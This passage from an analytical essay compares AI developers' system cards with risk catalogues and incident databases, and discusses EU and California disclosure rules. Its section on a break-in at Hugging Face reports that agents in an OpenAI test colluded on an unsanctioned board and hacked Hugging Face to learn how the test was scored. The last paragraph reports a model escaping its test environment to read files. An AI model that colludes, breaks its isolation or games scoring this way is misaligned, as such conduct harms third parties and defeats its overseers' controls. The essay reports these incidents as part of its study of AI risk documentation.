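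The length of a system card can hide its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* says that its results come from offline tests unless otherwise noted. These tests measure what the model can do, but not its effects on people and society.

The developer also runs most of the tests. Outsiders contribute, but they often have brief access and study a narrow subject. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September. METR used five tasks to study whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. Its summary in the system card doesn't assess whether the model is aligned. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

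### One card in seven domains

The contents list of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card allows a rough comparison with the catalogue. The table below groups the card's risk sections by the domain of harm Anthropic was testing for, with page counts measured from each heading to the next. It covers 149 pages and leaves out the introduction, the overview of the risk assessment process, the chapter on general capabilities and the appendix.

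| Domain | What Anthropic tested | Pages | Share of pages | Share of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned behaviour, automated AI research, the model's own welfare | 83 | 56% | 37% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Weapons, hacking, harmful requests, influence campaigns | 41 | 28% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads | 9 | 6% | 3% |
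| Discrimination and toxicity | Social and political bias, child safety | 7 | 5% | 44% |
| Misinformation | Honesty and invented facts | 5 | 3% | 10% |
| Overreliance and human agency | Conversations about suicide and eating disorders | 4 | 3% | under 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | No section | 0 | 0% | under 2% |

This example comes from one card by one company. Page counts also measure something different from the catalogue's short phrases, because a large chart fills space without adding a risk.

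Two sorting decisions strongly affect these percentages. First, the MIT taxonomy places the welfare of AI systems under AI system safety, and Anthropic devotes 27 pages to it, which is unusual. Without those pages, system safety would fall to 46% and misuse would rise to 34%. Second, the 30 pages on weapons and hacking count as misuse here because Anthropic describes its safeguards in these fields as protection against bad actors, but the taxonomy also has a subdomain for dangerous capabilities under system safety. Moving the pages there would reduce misuse to 7% and raise system safety to 76%.

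Discrimination and toxicity, the catalogue's largest domain, takes up only about one page in twenty of the card, whichever domains the weapons and welfare pages are assigned to. In the catalogue, the system safety domain consists almost entirely of reports that a model does something badly, while in the card it mainly covers a model deceiving people, evading controls or exceeding its instructions.

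The card's share for misuse, 28%, is also close to AIID's, but the card concentrates on different kinds of misuse. Weapons and cyberattacks take up 30 of its 41 misuse pages, but they made up under 1% of AIID's incidents when Rao and colleagues compared the records. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15%, and no heading in the card's contents list mentions fraud. The section on harmful requests may include some scams, but it is five pages long and covers many other subjects.

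Anthropic can reasonably argue that a company should test for biological attacks before one happens, because an attack could kill enormous numbers of people. Claude also produces only text, so it cannot generate the fake voices and videos in many of AIID's fraud cases. It could still write a fraudster's messages, however, and the card's headings do not show how well it resists doing so. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

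The card has no section on socioeconomic harm, even though it contains some of the relevant evidence. The capabilities chapter has about five pages on professional work, including a test of legal tasks. These results could be a starting point for assessing whether the model threatens paralegals' jobs, but the card presents them as an achievement.

Anthropic's later cards would probably give similar results. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with the same subjects, including weapons, hacking and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives section numbers for the November card that match those in the September card.

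### How other laboratories' documents compare

Other companies' cards can be much shorter than Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned informative tests without publishing the results. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

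The term "system card" covers very different documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 system cards from Meta, which mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Microsoft publishes similar information as "transparency notes", and Google prefers the term "model card". The researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, warn that customers find it hard to compare products without a standard format.

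Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each AI safety hazard an identification number, much as software companies number publicly known security flaws so that customers can check whether a program still has them. They also want developers to keep a system card up to date as they fix flaws. If a card and an AIID entry cited the same hazard number, researchers could match the warning to the harm, which Rao and colleagues could not do.

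*AI Transparency Atlas* tries to measure how complete such documents are. It finds clear differences between five frontier models. For example, the documents for Llama 4 emphasise its environmental footprint, those for Grok 4.1 concentrate on refusals and resistance to attack, and GPT-5 has the most extensive safety tests. It then gives each of 50 models a score out of 100. For each topic, a program searches the web for documentation, and three language models vote on whether it is detailed, superficial or absent. Companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic score about 80%, and most other providers score below 60%.

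The 50 models lost the most points on deception by the model (148), invented facts (124) and child safety (116). Each topic is worth four points per model, so they lost about three-quarters of the 200 points available on deception. Some of that loss is probably meaningless, because the 50 include vision models, and a program that labels photographs doesn't need a deception test.

The scoring scheme in *AI Transparency Atlas* gives five points each to cyber risk and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, three to bias, two to privacy and one to energy use. It has no item for fraud or job losses. A laboratory that writes mainly about catastrophic risks will therefore score well, and a score of 80% doesn't mean that it has documented 80% of what could go wrong.

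A study that started from social harms reached a much less flattering conclusion. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
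- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. The small space given to bias in Anthropic's card therefore fits a wider pattern, and someone else may well have run the missing tests.

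Outsiders cannot fill every gap, though. A researcher can test a chatbot for stereotypes by asking it thousands of questions, but cannot learn this way how much electricity its training used or what the data workers earned. In the one paragraph on these workers in its September card, Anthropic states that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe conditions, but it gives no wages. Reuel and colleagues learned from interviews with developers that companies give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them.

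### What developers have to publish

The European Union and California now have rules on what developers of the most powerful models should disclose. Chae and colleagues give the thresholds as 10²⁵ computing operations in training for the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ for California's SB 53. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for both laws.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may publish all of this in a system card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

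The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" send a detailed safety report to the European Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

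These lists closely resemble the long chapters of Anthropic's card. Anthropic had a policy on catastrophic risks before either set of rules existed, and legislators drew on what laboratories were already doing, so the law is probably not the original cause. But the rules give companies little reason to add the missing subjects. A scam that takes $15,000 from one family is far below California's threshold, no matter how many families lose money this way, unless the losses can be treated as a single incident.

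### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

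The kinds of record could each have included this event, or a warning of it, at different times.

| Record | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A warning, if the developer had tested for such behaviour | New tests and revised risk ratings for later models |
| Repository | The general risk, if a published framework named it | The specific risk, once a new framework describes it |
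| AIID | Nothing | The event, once a public source reports it |

A developer would have needed the right test to foresee the break-in, because testing one agent at a time would not reveal what 700 agents might do together. Anthropic's September card has about a page on hacking beyond the scope of the model's task. It has five pages on how well several agents work together, but these are in the capabilities chapter, where cooperation is a strength. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, cite the break-in as proof that cooperation between misaligned agents is no longer a hypothetical risk. They add that it is unclear whether the agents cooperated out of any regard for one another.

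Incidents can change system cards quickly. Anthropic attributes its higher misalignment risk rating to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, which may include the incidents in its own prospectus. Three weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment tests now included scenarios modelled on real incidents. This is good practice, but it makes any later match between cards and incidents weaker evidence of foresight, as with RiskRAG's drafts.

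The repository already included risks from AI systems that pursue their own goals and from interactions between several AI systems. A reader could have learned from it that groups of agents might behave dangerously, but probably not that they would attack another company to find out how a test was marked.

The break-in should easily qualify for AIID because it is a specific event with an identifiable developer and an obvious victim. It is harder to classify. "AI pursuing its own goals" seems the best subdomain, but a language model might well classify it as malicious use because it was a cyberattack, even though no human attacker was behind it.

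Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) can record only what somebody has made public. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in the closed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it in the system card "for transparency". A journalist would have had little reason to cover the incident, and little chance of learning about it without the system card.
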